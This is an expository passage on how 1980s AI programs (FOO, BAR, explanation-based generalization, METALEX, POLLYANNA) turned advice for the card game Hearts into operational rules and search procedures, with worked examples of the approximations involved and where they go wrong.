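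The derivation so far also never used the list of cards that carry points. The same steps lead to the same formula whether only hearts count, as in the simplest version of the game, or the queen of spades counts too. An adviser who changed the penalty cards would have to edit only one definition, which is close to what McCarthy had wanted.

### Replacing what the player cannot know

Every step so far has preserved the meaning of the coded advice, but the player still cannot follow it. Unless she plays last, she has to choose a card before she knows who will win the trick or which cards the others will add. Unfolding more definitions would not supply this information, because it depends on the other players' cards and choices.

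Ellman summarizes the rest of the derivation as "several additional transformations" and then gives the final formula. One possible route to it uses the definition of the winner. I win exactly when my card is in the suit led and no other card of that suit beats it. Substituting this for (= (trick-winner) me) changes the goal to preventing these three conditions from all being true: the trick has points, my card is in the suit led, and my card is the highest of that suit.

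In logic, denying that A, B and C are all true is the same as saying that if A and B are true, C is false. The goal can therefore become a conditional:

(achieve (=> (and (trick-has-points) (in-suit-led (card-of me))) (not (highest-in-suit-led (card-of me)))))

This means "if the trick has points and my card is in the suit led, make sure my card is not the highest of that suit". It is still equivalent to the coded advice. The player can check one of its three parts, whether the card she is considering is in the suit led. The other two depend on cards she may not have seen.

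FOO's rules included two ways to approximate a condition that the player cannot check. One replaces a condition P with (high (probability P)), meaning that P is likely. The other replaces P with (possible P), which counts as true unless the player knows that P is false. The derivation applies the second to "the trick has points", which becomes "the trick may have points". A player can check this new condition, which is false, for example, when everyone else has played, no point card is on the table, and her own card carries no points.

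This is the first approximate step. The new condition covers every trick that has points, since any such trick could have had them, but it also covers tricks that turn out to have none. The player will therefore sometimes be careful when she doesn't need to be, but the substitution will never lead her to relax in a trick that does have points.

The other approximation replaces "not the highest of its suit" with "low", and gives the final rule:

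(achieve (=> (and (possible (trick-has-points)) (in-suit-led (card-of me))) (low (card-of me))))

Ellman reads this as advice to play low when following suit in any trick that might turn out to have points. The formula also covers the player who leads, since her card is always in the suit led.

Low cards lose more often because more cards beat them. Suppose Anna leads a club and a single opponent follows with a club drawn at random from the other twelve. Anna loses the trick nine times in twelve if she led the five, and only twice in twelve if she led the queen. But "low" describes one card, while "not the highest" compares that card with others. A low card can therefore win if the others are lower, and a king is safe if someone has already played the ace to the same trick.

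The word "low" also has to be defined before a program can use it. Someone would have to choose a number for it, as Waterman had to for a "quite large" pot, or let the program prefer the lowest card available.

### Where the rule and the advice disagree

A few situations show the drawbacks of the approximations. The first is Ellman's example of a student watching a teacher play. The table assumes that "low" means the lowest card available and that the coded advice is the version about a single trick.

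| Situation | Cards that satisfy the coded advice | Card the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has led the eight of hearts. You hold the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. | The seven, four or two, for certain | The two |
| Someone has led the ace of clubs, and another player is still to come. You hold the king and three of clubs. | Either | The three |
| You play last, with the nine and five of clubs on the table. You hold the ace and two of clubs. | Either, as the trick has no points | Either, as the trick cannot have points |
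| You lead, holding the four of hearts and the nine of clubs. One opponent holds the three of hearts and the jack of clubs. The other holds the ten of clubs and the six of diamonds. | The nine of clubs | The four of hearts |

The last row is the only one where following the rule violates the advice. The player leads the four of hearts because it is her lower card, but one opponent has to follow with the three and the other has no hearts, so the four wins and takes at least two points. The nine of clubs would have lost to the jack. She could not have known this without seeing the other hands, so any rule she could follow would fail in some deals of this kind.

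The first two rows are more troubling because the player had all the information she needed. In Ellman's example, the teacher plays the seven of hearts. The student explains that it is the highest heart certain to lose, and that it is better to get rid of a high card when this is safe because high cards are more likely to take tricks later. The rule would play the two and keep the seven. In the second row, it would keep a king that the player could have thrown away safely.

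Two decisions cause this. The first was to replace "not the highest" with "low", which ignores the cards already on the table. The last player in each trick can see every card that matters, so in the three-player game a third of all choices need no guesswork about whether a card will win. The final rule treats that player the same as the one who leads. The second decision was the human coder's, to limit the advice to one trick, so even a perfectly accurate version of the coded advice would rank the seven and the two equally.

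Ellman agrees about the two approximations, but he also counts the condition about following suit as a loss of generality, because the original advice "purports to apply to any situation". For a single trick, this condition loses nothing. A card of another suit cannot win, so a player who is not following suit has already satisfied the advice and needs no rule. Ellman is right about the English advice, though, since a void player who discards the queen of spades avoids thirteen points that she might otherwise take later. FOO could not have recovered that implication, because the expression it received did not contain it.

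The definitions also leave out how many points a trick contains. Taking any point card counts as taking points, so a trick with one heart is as bad as one with the queen of spades. Someone who tells a friend to avoid taking points would normally expect her to take one heart now if it saved her from taking the queen later.

Ellman suggests that a program like FOO could use examples to choose its approximations. The program would look for a translation of the advice that also predicted what a good player did. A rule to play the lowest card predicts the two, but the teacher played the seven of hearts, so this example would count against that rule. A rule to play the highest card below the best one on the table predicts the seven. FOO did not use examples, and it had no other evidence about which approximation served a player better.

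### The choice of approximation

The two approximation rules can give very different results for the same advice. "Don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left" shows this more clearly than the low-card rule. Unfolding the definition of "void" turns the condition into the equivalent "some opponent's hand contains no card of the suit". This is no more useful to a player who cannot see the hands, so the program needs an approximation as soon as it has unfolded the definition.

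If FOO uses "possible", the advice becomes "don't lead a suit in which some opponent may be void". At the start of a game, this forbids every lead. Whatever cards Anna holds, one opponent may have all the clubs she cannot see, leaving the others void, and the same is true of the other suits. The approximation only made the low-card rule cautious, but it makes the void-suit advice useless.

The version with "high probability" works better. Suppose Anna holds four clubs in a four-player game. The other nine are split among three hands of thirteen cards, and the chance that at least one opponent has no clubs is about 4.4%. A rule that forbids leading a suit when an opponent is likely to be void in it would let her lead a club. After two club tricks in which everyone follows suit, the opponents have three clubs left, and nobody is void only if each opponent started with exactly three. The chance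 that someone is void has risen to about 84%, ignoring any clue from which clubs they chose to play, so the rule would now forbid a club lead.

This version leaves more work to do, however. The player can decide whether something is possible by checking what is already known, but deciding whether it has a high probability requires a way to calculate the probability and a threshold for "high." Replacing "void" with "probably void" specifies what the player must estimate but not how to estimate it. Somebody, or a further series of transformations, still has to supply a procedure like Waterman's formula for the opponent's hand.

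Later work made the distinction between exact and approximate steps explicit. Richard Keller designed a related system, LEXCOP, to find efficient tests for mathematical concepts, though according to Ellman he apparently worked it out only on paper. Keller sorted its rules into those that preserve a concept, those that narrow it and those that widen it. A user who knows which kinds of rule a derivation used can tell which way the result may err. By this scheme, "possible" widens the condition about points, but "low" is neither a narrowing nor a widening, because it admits some cards that win and excludes some that lose.

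Ellman (1988) tested a program called POLLYANNA on Hearts. It applied simplifying assumptions systematically and used truth-preserving reformulations to make them more effective. POLLYANNA gave up accuracy for speed because the theories it started from would take too long to compute exactly. A faster computer would not have helped a Hearts player who used FOO's rules, because she gave up accuracy only because she couldn't see the other hands.

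### What FOO left to people

FOO addressed only operationalization, one of the five steps in *Automated Advice Taking*. The system that Mostow and Hayes-Roth outlined in 1979 was meant to start from natural language, but FOO did not read English. Someone had to recognise that "taking points" meant the event (take-points me) and not, say, a player's score going up at the end of the game.

The user contributed even more by choosing the rules. If only two rules applied at each step of a 100-step derivation, there would be about 10³⁰ possible sequences, and most would be useless. The user needed a good idea of where the derivation was going to see, for example, that unfolding "trick" would expose an event that the program could discard. Choosing the rules also gave the user some control over what the advice came to mean. With different rules, Mostow could turn the same advice into a search through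 possible tricks. He later transferred part of the choice to a second program, BAR.

FOO contributed to the derivation by letting its user apply a rule only as written, so nobody could jump from "avoid taking points" to "play low" because it sounded reasonable. Each step had a stated justification, and a critic could find the exact place where the meaning changed. This safeguard is weaker because Mostow also wrote the rules. A researcher who gets stuck halfway through a derivation can add the rule it needs, and the finished sequence will look just as systematic. The best evidence that Mostow didn't do this is that the rules don't mention cards and that he also tried his methods on music. A stronger test would have been to give the program and its rules to someone else, with advice that Mostow had never seen.

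FOO's formulas show that low cards are a reasonable substitute for losing cards, but they also don't measure how often a player who follows the rule still takes points. Ellman reports that Keller proposed measuring this kind of error in METALEX, a planned successor to LEXCOP. METALEX would test an approximate concept on real cases and count how often it wrongly included or excluded something, so that a person or program could decide whether the approximation was good enough.

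FOO also converted each piece of advice separately. Suppose Anna is on lead with the two of clubs and the king of diamonds, and she knows that Ben has no clubs. The low-card rule selects the two of clubs. The void-suit advice rules it out, leaving the king of diamonds, which is more likely to win the trick. The low-card rule is better if Clara still has a club, and the void-suit advice may be better if she doesn't. FOO had no way to decide which rule to follow, so a person would have had to settle each conflict or write another rule to do so.

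## How the same advice became a search procedure

The low-card rule leaves a player very little to work out during a game, since she just plays the lowest card she may play. Mostow also used FOO to turn "avoid taking points" into a procedure that does far more of its work during the game, going through the ways the current trick could end before it selects a card. Michalski, Carbonell and Mitchell (1983) included his chapter on this conversion, *Machine Transformation of Advice into a Heuristic Search Procedure*, among the chapters on learning from instruction in *Machine Learning*.

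Fürnkranz and colleagues treat the two results as separate pieces of advice. The low-card rule can't guarantee that a player avoids points, but in their paraphrase, the search procedure suggests cards that will definitely do so during the current trick.

### A template for search

In a heuristic search, a program builds sequences of choices, called paths, and looks for one that meets some condition. A route planner, for example, starts from home, adds one road at a time, drops routes that are already too long, and stops when a route reaches the destination. Whatever the subject, the procedure specifies what a path is, how to extend one, which paths to reject before they are complete, and what counts as success. FOO had to rewrite the advice until it specified all four.

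One can reconstruct the main steps from FOO's definitions and the resulting procedure, but FOO's user may have taken them in a different order and in smaller stages.

The search can start from the same unfolding of "avoid" and "trick" as the low-card rule. This unfolding splits a trick into two events, playing the cards and taking them. The low-card derivation set aside the first event, but the search needs it. "Each player plays a card" is a series of choices, so it can fill the first two places in the template. A path is the list of cards played to the trick so far, and the next player extends it by adding a card.

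The cards on the table already determine who wins the trick, so taking it involves no choice and can therefore serve as the test of a complete path. It follows from the matching FOO used before that I take points in a trick exactly when the trick has points and I win it.

The word "not" causes more trouble. A search finds a path that meets a condition, but the advice is to prevent something. The obvious solution would be to look for a trick in which I take no points, and that search would be nearly worthless. Most cards have some happy ending, provided that the other players cooperate. What I need to know about a card is that no continuation gives me points. The program can establish this by searching for a continuation that does:

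safe(c) means that no complete path in which I play c has both points in the trick and me as the winner.

The card is therefore unsafe for the player if the program finds a successful path, and safe if it runs out of paths without finding one.

| Part of the template | What fills it in Hearts |
|---|---|
| Path | The cards played to the trick so far, in order |
| Extension | The next player adds a card |
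| Rejection | Nothing at first |
| Success | All have played, the trick has points, and I am the winner |

To extend a path with an opponent's card, the program also needs to know which cards the opponent may play, and the rules make that depend on a hidden hand. The program can instead use every card that the opponent might legally play, given what it has seen. This is the "possible" approximation again. The wider set includes every card the opponent really can play, so a card that passes the search will not take points. The only error the search can make is to reject a card because of a hand that nobody holds.

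### From generate-and-test to a usable search

When the rejection row is empty, the procedure is generate-and-test. The program produces every complete path and only then checks each one. This is correct but wasteful, as a single trick shows.

To put numbers on the search, suppose Anna, Ben and Clara play with 51 cards, leaving out the two of diamonds so that each player gets 17. All three play clubs on the first trick. Ben leads the ten of clubs to the second, Anna plays next and Clara plays last. Anna has 16 cards. Her clubs are the jack, nine and four, and she has four hearts but not the queen of spades. She has seen her own 16 cards, the three from the first trick and Ben's ten, so 31 cards are hidden from her.

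| What the program requires of a path | Paths left |
|---|---|
| Three different cards from the pack | 124,950 |
| The first card is the ten of clubs | 2,450 |
| The second is one of Anna's three clubs | 147 |
| The third is a card that Anna has not seen | 93 |
| The second card beats the ten | 31 |
| The third card carries points | 10 |

Most of the reduction comes from testing conditions earlier. Generating only the sequences that begin with the ten of clubs takes much less computation than generating all 124,950 and discarding the rest. The rule about following suit can also be applied earlier, so that the program considers only Anna's legal cards instead of checking at the end whether the card she played was legal.

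The requirement that Anna's card beat the ten is harder to derive, because it comes from a condition about the finished trick. Anna wins only if her card beats every other card of the suit led, so it must beat the ten. The program can check this as soon as she has played. If she plays the nine, she cannot win whatever Clara does, so the program can drop all 31 continuations at once.

The other half of the success test cannot be moved earlier in this way. When Anna plays, the trick has no points, but Clara may still add some. A program that rejected every path without points at that stage would wrongly classify the jack as safe. A test can be moved earlier only if a path that fails it at that point could not pass it later. This is true of the test for a beaten card, since the card stays beaten, but not of the test for points. Whoever chooses the transformations has to recognize which tests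 qualify.

Next, the program can remove choices that can't add points to the trick. Once Anna has played the jack, Clara might hold any of 31 cards: six clubs, nine hearts, the queen of spades, and fifteen other spades and diamonds. If Clara plays a club, all three cards are clubs and the trick has no points, whoever wins it. The fifteen other spades and diamonds don't add points either, so the program needs to consider only the nine hearts and the queen of spades.

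The last refinement is to order the choices that remain. If Clara has no clubs, she can throw the queen of spades on the jack. A program that tries that card first finds that the jack is unsafe after one path and can skip the other nine. Ordering doesn't help when a card is safe, because the program then has to check every continuation it has not already ruled out.

With these refinements, the program examines one complete path instead of 124,950 and reaches the same answer. Generate-and-test would also have approved the nine and the four and rejected the jack.

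Even the larger number is trivial for a modern computer, but it grows quickly with the length of the path. Two tricks make a path of six cards, and there are almost 13 billion sequences of six different cards from this pack.

### What the search concludes about Anna's clubs

The nine and the four are safe whatever Clara does, because Ben's ten beats both. Ben takes the trick unless Clara plays a higher club. If Clara has no clubs and throws the queen of spades, Ben gets the thirteen points.

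If Anna plays the jack instead, Clara may beat it with the queen, king or ace of clubs. If Clara has only lower clubs, Anna wins a trick without points. But if Clara has no clubs, the jack wins, and Anna takes one point if Clara discards a heart or thirteen if she discards the queen of spades.

The search therefore returns two cards for Anna, the nine and the four, without ranking them. It also corrects the low-card rule's two most awkward choices from earlier, because a player can now play the seven of hearts under the eight or the king of clubs under the ace.

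Its weakness is that it takes no account of how likely a danger is. In Anna's case, Clara is void only if all six hidden clubs are in Ben's hand. If every arrangement of the hidden cards is equally likely, the chance of that is about 0.7%. Otherwise the jack costs no points, and Anna gets rid of a card that could hurt her later. Here is how the risk changes if the same clubs come up after more rounds of the suit, with everyone following each time:

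| Earlier tricks, all in clubs | Hidden clubs | Chance that Clara is void | Search's verdict on the jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 0.7% | Unsafe |
| Two | 3 | 10% | Unsafe |
| Three | 0 | 100% | Unsafe |

In the first case, the average penalty for playing the jack on this trick is less than a tenth of a point, even if Clara could always throw the queen of spades when void. In the last, Clara is certain to discard, and the jack is a terrible card to play. A good player would treat the two cases very differently, but the search rejects the jack in both because it rejects any card that could lead to a bad ending.

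It is harder for Anna to be certain when she leads. If she leads the four of clubs while the three is still hidden, Ben might follow with the three and Clara might throw a heart, so the four is unsafe. If the two and three are gone, the four is safe as long as any club is still hidden, because the opponent who holds it must follow suit with a higher club.

The program can detect this only if it considers the two hidden hands together. If it allows for a void in each hand separately, it will treat it as possible for both opponents to discard on the four, even though at least one of them must hold the missing clubs. How the program represents the possibilities can therefore determine whether it finds a safe card.

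On many leads Anna has no safe card, so a strict search finds nothing, but she still has to play something. The low-card rule would at least give her a card that will probably lose. The search is most useful to the last player in a trick, who can see every other card played, while the low-card rule is most useful to the first.

### The four or the nine

The low-card rule, read strictly, selects the four of clubs, because it is Anna's lowest club and Clara might add points to the trick. The four is safe, so playing it satisfies the advice on this trick, but it is still probably the wrong card.

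Suppose Ben later leads the six of clubs and Anna plays second again. If she has kept the jack and four, she can play the four and let somebody else win. If she has kept the jack and nine, both of her clubs beat the six. If Clara has no clubs, she can then throw the queen of spades, and Anna will take it. The nine would also have lost to Ben's ten on the earlier trick, so by playing the four, Anna used up a card that could have let her avoid winning this one.

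Ellman gives a general rule for the student who watches a teacher play: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose. In his second example, the ten of spades is on the table and the student holds the ace, eight and four of spades, so the rule selects the eight. The same reasoning favours Anna's nine, even though no heart is on the table yet.

A very small change to the search can produce this choice. If the program tries Anna's clubs from the highest down and stops at the first safe one, it rejects the jack and selects the nine. If it starts from the lowest, it selects the four, and she gains nothing over the low-card rule. The search order therefore determines which card she plays, although it looks like a way to save time. The version that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe avoids this problem by suggesting a set of cards, but something else must then choose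 from the set.

Their wording of the low-card rule allows any card below the highest so far once the trick has points, so it is also less restrictive than "play the lowest card". It would not apply when only Ben's ten of clubs has been played, because the trick has no points yet. If he had led the ten of hearts and Anna held the jack, nine and four of hearts, it would have allowed both the nine and the four. This wording uses the cards on the table, so it loses much less information than "low" does. But it does not help Anna see the danger of playing the jack of clubs, because that danger comes from a card Clara has not yet played.

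The nine isn't always better, either. Mostow also made operational the advice to lead spades to force out the queen, and a player needs the lead to do that. If Anna wants to win a trick soon, she may prefer to keep the nine and jack and accept some risk. Neither version of "avoid taking points" includes this purpose.

### When a player should take points

Both procedures consider only one trick because the human coder limited the advice that way. In the choice between the four and the nine, this leaves Anna slightly less safe later. When someone is shooting the moon, it can lead to the opposite of the right decision.

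Suppose that near the end of a game Anna has taken 25 of the 26 points and only one heart is left. Ben leads the ten of clubs, Anna still has the jack and nine, and Clara has no clubs and must throw the last heart. Leaving aside the bonus for the jack of diamonds, the scores come out as follows:

| Anna plays | Who takes the last heart | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Ben | 25 | 1 | 0 |
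| Jack | Anna | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The search rejects the jack, and the low-card rule selects the nine. Both choices follow the advice to avoid taking points on this trick but ruin Anna's game.

The situation is reversed if Ben has taken the 25 points. If Anna plays the nine, he takes the last heart, and she and Clara score 26 each. If she plays the jack, she takes the heart herself, scores one point and leaves Ben with 25. So she should take the point, even though she can't shoot the moon herself.

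More computation on this trick would not help, because the program already has the right answer to the question encoded in the advice. It would need different advice, or a search that continues to the end of the game and compares final scores. That search would be much larger. In Anna's earlier position, the 31 hidden cards can be divided between Ben and Clara in about 300 million ways, and each division allows a great many lines of play.

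Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the advice they took from Mostow doesn't cover shooting the moon or capturing the jack of diamonds. An adviser could add an exception for tricks in which one player has taken all the points so far. That condition is operational, since everyone can see who takes each trick. But it also holds as soon as any player has taken the first heart of the game, when an attempt to take the other 25 points is usually hopeless. The adviser would still have to say when an attempt is serious enough to justify taking points, which again depends on the hidden cards.

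## BAR and the question of what counts as operational

In both conversions of "avoid taking points", a person chose every transformation and FOO only carried it out. The choice was hard because many rules applied at each step, often in several places in the same formula. If a program has 100 rules, a formula has 30 parts, and a third of the rules fit each part, the user faces about 1,000 possible next steps.

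Mostow wrote BAR, the successor to FOO, to reduce this number. Mostow reports that BAR cut the number of alternatives by a factor of 1,000 compared with FOO, although a user still had to choose between plans. How much this helps depends on whether the alternatives are single steps or whole derivations, since a choice among 1,000 steps would become trivial but 10³⁰ possible derivations would still leave 10²⁷.

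### How BAR looked for a useful transformation

BAR used means-ends analysis, a method that Newell, Shaw and Simon had built into the General Problem Solver. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and selects an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents it from using the operator, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. For example, a traveller at home who wants to be at the airport would notice the distance and choose to drive. Driving requires being at the car, so the traveller would then choose to walk there.

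A person wrote the General Problem Solver's difference table, which lists the operators that reduce each kind of difference. BAR had no such table, so it had to determine which parts of a formula were not operational and which rules would remove them.

It recognised the troublesome parts by labels attached to each term. Ellman reports in his survey that BAR marked "point-cards" as operational, because a player always knows which cards carry points, and "void" as not operational. The labels depended on the kind of expression. The table adds some further examples from Hearts:

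| Kind of expression | Label if operational | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | evaluable | This card is a heart | Ben is void in clubs |
| Function | computable | The number of cards in my hand | The highest card in Ben's hand |
| Event | controllable | I play a card | Ben plays a card |
| Constraint | achievable | My card is low | My card loses |

General rules extended the labels to longer expressions. One was "An evaluable constraint on a controllable variable is achievable". Anna controls which card she plays, and she can tell whether a card is low, so BAR could conclude that she can play a low card. The rule is slightly too broad, because it also covers "play a club", which a player with no clubs cannot do.

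BAR looked for a helpful rule by analysing the transformations themselves. Unfolding "void", for example, removes that word and introduces a statement about the cards in someone's hand. Replacing a condition with "this condition is possible" removes the need to know whether the condition is true. Because BAR could work out these effects, nobody had to list them in a table, and Mostow could add a transformation without modifying the problem-solver, much as McCarthy had wanted advisers to add a fact without modifying the Advice Taker.

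BAR also planned in an abstraction space, a simplified version of the problem in which a program works out the outline of a solution before the details. An outline for the void-suit advice might be to expose the hidden condition and then connect it with something the player has seen. The program would look for individual rules only after finding a promising outline. Without an outline, a bad early choice may go unnoticed for dozens of steps.

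A better search method might have reduced the need for a user's guidance, but not removed it. As Mostow writes, BAR could operationalize the same piece of advice in very different ways, depending on the sequence of transformations it used.

### Two ways to detect a void

The void-suit advice has at least two good conversions. One depends on what an opponent has done, and the other depends on how many cards of the suit the player has seen. Both derivations below start from FOO's definition of a void and the rules of Hearts, though BAR may have divided the work into different steps.

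Unfolding void(Ben, clubs) gives "Ben's hand contains no clubs". Anna cannot compute what is in Ben's hand, so the program has to connect its contents with something visible. The rule about following suit provides one connection. For any suit s and any trick t that Ben doesn't lead:

led(s, t), has(Ben, s, t) → plays(Ben, s, t)

This means that if somebody leads a suit and Ben has a card of it, he plays one. If the conclusion is false although the first condition is true, the other condition must be false:

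led(s, t), not plays(Ben, s, t) → not has(Ben, s, t)

So if somebody led clubs and Ben played a diamond, he had no clubs at that moment. Anna can check this because she saw both cards. But the trick is over, and she needs to know what Ben has now. This is a small instance of the frame problem again, because nothing in the derivation yet rules out Ben having picked up a club since then.

This step is easy in Hearts because players only lose cards once play begins, so a player who has no clubs will never get one. The program can therefore replace "Ben is void in clubs" with "Ben failed to follow suit on an earlier club trick". In the three-player game, this requires eight yes-or-no entries, one for each suit for each of the two opponents. The program can update them after every card instead of searching all the earlier tricks.

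When the history rule classifies an opponent as void, it is always right. But it misses voids that nobody has revealed yet, so the converted advice forbids only some of the leads that the original forbids. For example, Ben may first reveal his void by throwing the queen of spades on Anna's king of clubs, which is what she wanted the advice to prevent.

The other conversion uses the fact that the pack contains thirteen clubs:

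hidden clubs = 13 − clubs played − clubs in my hand

Anna can compute this number at any time. If it is zero, both opponents are void. If it is one, exactly one of them is, since they cannot both hold the same card. For larger numbers the program has to settle for an approximation, such as replacing "void" with "probably void". Here is the chance that at least one opponent is void when each has ten cards left, if every arrangement of the hidden cards is equally likely:

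| Hidden clubs | Chance that an opponent is void |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 1 | 100% |

With a threshold of 40%, the advice becomes "don't lead a suit if at most two of its cards are hidden". This rule requires very little memory, but it is a further approximation because it doesn't depend on the size of the hands. If the opponents have only two cards each, two hidden clubs give a 33% chance of a void, which is below the threshold, but the rule still forbids the lead.

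The two rules can disagree in either direction:

| What Anna has seen | History rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ben threw a diamond on the first club trick, and eight clubs are hidden. | Don't lead clubs | Clubs allowed |
| Everyone followed suit on three club tricks, and two clubs are hidden. | Clubs allowed | Don't lead clubs |

The counting rule is wrong in the first case, because Ben is certainly void. In the second, the history rule allows a lead that may well be dangerous. A good player would combine both kinds of evidence. For example, once Ben has shown that he is void, Clara must hold all eight hidden clubs, so the table of chances no longer applies.

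Under BAR's labels, both conversions are finished because they contain only things Anna can observe or do. The labels give no reason to prefer either one. When the user chose between such plans, they also chose which mistakes the program would make in following the advice.

### Turning one proof into a rule

In the 1980s, researchers in explanation-based learning faced the same problem, though no one was advising their programs. Each program had a domain theory that determined, in principle, which things belonged to a concept, but the theory was often awkward to use directly. The program received a single example, proved that it belonged to the concept, and turned the proof into a general rule.

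Ellman's survey relates this to Mostow's work. He argues that the rules in such a program already contain the information needed to recognise the concept, but only implicitly, so proving that an example fits resembles translating a non-operational description into an operational one. He describes Patrick Winston's program ANALOGY, which started from the definition of a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel. Because a program cannot directly observe that an object is liftable, ANALOGY used information about suitcases to connect "liftable" with physical features of a cup. Suitcases are liftable because they are light and graspable, and they are graspable because they have handles.

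Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli gave this kind of learning a standard form in 1986. Their method, explanation-based generalization, takes four inputs: a goal concept, a domain theory, an example, and an operationality criterion that specifies which terms the learned rule may contain. They illustrate it with the question of when it is safe to stack one object on another. Either the lower object must not be fragile, or the upper one must be lighter. These are the parts of the theory that the example uses:

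lighter(x, y) → safe_to_stack(x, y)
weight(x, w), weight(y, u), w < u → lighter(x, y)
volume(x, v), density(x, d) → weight(x, v × d)
endtable(y) → weight(y, 5)

The last line supplies an assumed weight for any end table. In the example, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 stands on a blue end table. The proof has four steps:

1. The box weighs 1 × 0.1, which is 0.1.
2. The table weighs 5, because it is an end table.
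3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
4. It is therefore safe to stack the box on the table.

The program then keeps whatever the proof needed and drops the rest. The colours disappear because no step used them. The particular box becomes any x, and its volume and density become v and d. The number 5 stays, because it came from the theory and not from this particular table. The result is:

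volume(x, v), density(x, d), v × d < 5, endtable(y) → safe_to_stack(x, y)

The operationality criterion determines how far the program keeps replacing terms with others. The learned rule may use terms that describe examples, such as volume and density, and a few others that are easy to evaluate, such as "less than". A rule that used "x is lighter than y" would be shorter and more general, but the program would have to work out the weights each time.

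The example also settles some of the choices that BAR left to its user, because it directs the proof towards the weights of the objects and away from whether the table is fragile. The same method could produce the history rule in Hearts. Suppose a program is given a game in which Ben discards a diamond on a club trick and later turns out to have had no clubs. It could prove from the rules that he must have been void in clubs, generalize the proof, and obtain the rule for every opponent and suit.

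No such example would produce the counting rule with its 40% threshold. When two clubs are hidden, the rules of Hearts don't imply that anyone is void, so there is no proof to generalize. Explanation-based generalization can replace a user's choices when an exact conversion exists, but it can't make the approximations that much of the Hearts advice depends on.

Even an exact proof yields only one way of recognising a concept. Ellman makes this point about LEX-II, a program that learned when particular steps were useful in solving integrals. Its explanations either preserved the meaning of a concept or narrowed it, so each learned rule gave conditions that were sufficient but not necessary. To cover other cases, a program needs examples with different proofs.

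### When an operational rule costs too much

A list of permitted terms shows whether a program can evaluate a rule, but not how long the evaluation will take. According to one of BAR's general rules, "A computable function of evaluable arguments is itself evaluable". That rule would accept a calculation that examines all 300 million ways of dividing 31 hidden cards between Ben and Clara. Each division is easy to examine, but examining all of them during play would delay the game.

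Conditions that are quick to check can also slow a program down when there are too many of them. Ellman raises this possibility about SOAR, a problem-solving program by John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell that stored the results of its searches as new rules. In a sliding-tile puzzle, SOAR at first got stuck three times while working out how to put the blank square in its place, but after learning it could solve the same problem without getting stuck. Ellman points out that checking the new rules takes time at every decision, so the difficult work may only have moved to another part of the program. Steven Minton, who studied the same effect in a planning program at Carnegie Mellon, called it the utility problem.

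Keller concluded that a description can be more or less operational. His METALEX was to measure how much processor time the program spent on each part of a concept description and use the result to decide which part most needed rewriting. BAR, by contrast, labeled each term as either operational or not.

In 1988 Keller proposed a new definition, under which a description is operational for a given program if the program can use it and doing so improves the program's performance in the way its designers want. "Always play your highest card" passes Mostow's test but fails Keller's, because it makes a player do worse. The counting rule might pass Keller's test for a program that has to choose a card immediately and fail it for one that has time to calculate the odds.

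Gruber (1989), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge*, distinguishes two senses of making advice operational, which are making it executable and making it more useful. He argues that people who build expert systems have to do both. In one medical project, a physician said he chose tests to meet goals such as starting with inexpensive ones that gave fast results and keeping the patient safe from serious illness. To act on these goals, a program needs information about what each test achieves and when to suspect a dangerous disease. It also needs a sensible way to choose when the test that would detect the disease is slow and expensive, and it could still lack one even if each goal were executable separately.

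Keller's definition is harder to apply than Mostow's. Someone who knows what the program can observe and do can check whether a rule satisfies Mostow's definition by reading it, but usually has to run the program to find out whether the rule satisfies Keller's. Keller's definition also combines two questions that are easier to investigate separately, whether the program can carry out the advice and whether the advice is good. If advice fails to help, the adviser needs to know which of these was the problem.

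Mostow compared the approaches in a 1987 paper, *Searching for Operational Concept Descriptions in BAR, MetaLEX, and EBG*, where EBG stands for explanation-based generalization. He treated all three as searches for a description that a program could use. They differ mainly in what guides the search. BAR compares the labels on a formula with the labels it needs, and leaves a person to choose among the remaining plans. Explanation-based generalization follows the proof of an example. METALEX uses measurements of the running program, so it has evidence that BAR lacked about the efficiency and accuracy of an approximation.

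### Deriving Hearts heuristics without an adviser

POLLYANNA started from the rules and aim of Hearts, with no advice. Ellman (1988), in *Mechanical Generation of Heuristics for Intractable Theories*, gives the program a definition of the best card as the one with the lowest expected final score. To apply it, a player would have to average over all the deals that fit what she has seen. For each deal, she would have to predict every later card, assuming that the other players choose theirs by the same calculation.

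Ellman's remedy was a small set of general assumptions that are usually false but shorten the calculation. One is that a function's value is constant, whatever its inputs. Another is that all the possible values of an uncertain quantity are equally likely. A third is that two uncertain events are independent.

These assumptions are enough to derive the low-card rule. A player's score on a trick is the number of points in it if she wins, and zero otherwise. The program treats the score from later tricks as a constant, which leaves only the current trick. It then assumes that every possible number of points in the trick is equally likely, whichever card she plays. Her choice now affects only her chance of winning, which the lowest card minimizes.

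The same assumptions can also give a different rule. If the program treats winning and losing as equally likely and looks at the points instead, it recommends the card with the fewest points. Four other combinations also take later tricks into account. With these, when no legal card risks winning, the program recommends getting rid of either the highest card or the one with the most points.

Getting rid of high cards corrects one of the mistakes in FOO's version. A player with the king and three of clubs cannot win a trick on which someone has led the ace, so she throws the king. But the teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts under an eight still plays the two when she should play the seven. Her queen could win the trick, and as Ellman words the heuristic, one risky card is enough to make her play her lowest.

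Ellman judged that the heuristics produced play at the level of a human novice. POLLYANNA also produced more complex strategies, but none was both efficient and as good as an expert's. When it kept more of the original theory, it soon needed too much computation.

People still contributed a great deal. A user chose each assumption and the part of the formula to which the program applied it, so Ellman called the process "mechanical" but not "automatic". He had also found the assumptions by studying records of human games and a book on Hearts, then asking what one would have to assume to derive the players' heuristics from the rules. This makes the program's derivation of familiar Hearts heuristics less surprising. Better evidence comes from job scheduling. Ellman (1989), in *Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories*, reports that POLLYANNA also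 derived the known rule of taking the job with the earliest deadline first.

The program's other half tested the approximations on examples from a teacher, as Ellman had suggested a program like FOO might do. He found a gradual trade-off between speed and accuracy across the different versions. A user could set targets for both, and the program would look for a version that met them. But the experiments used a form of Hearts without shooting the moon, so they could not show the worst consequences of always avoiding points.

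### Approximations that keep the best solution

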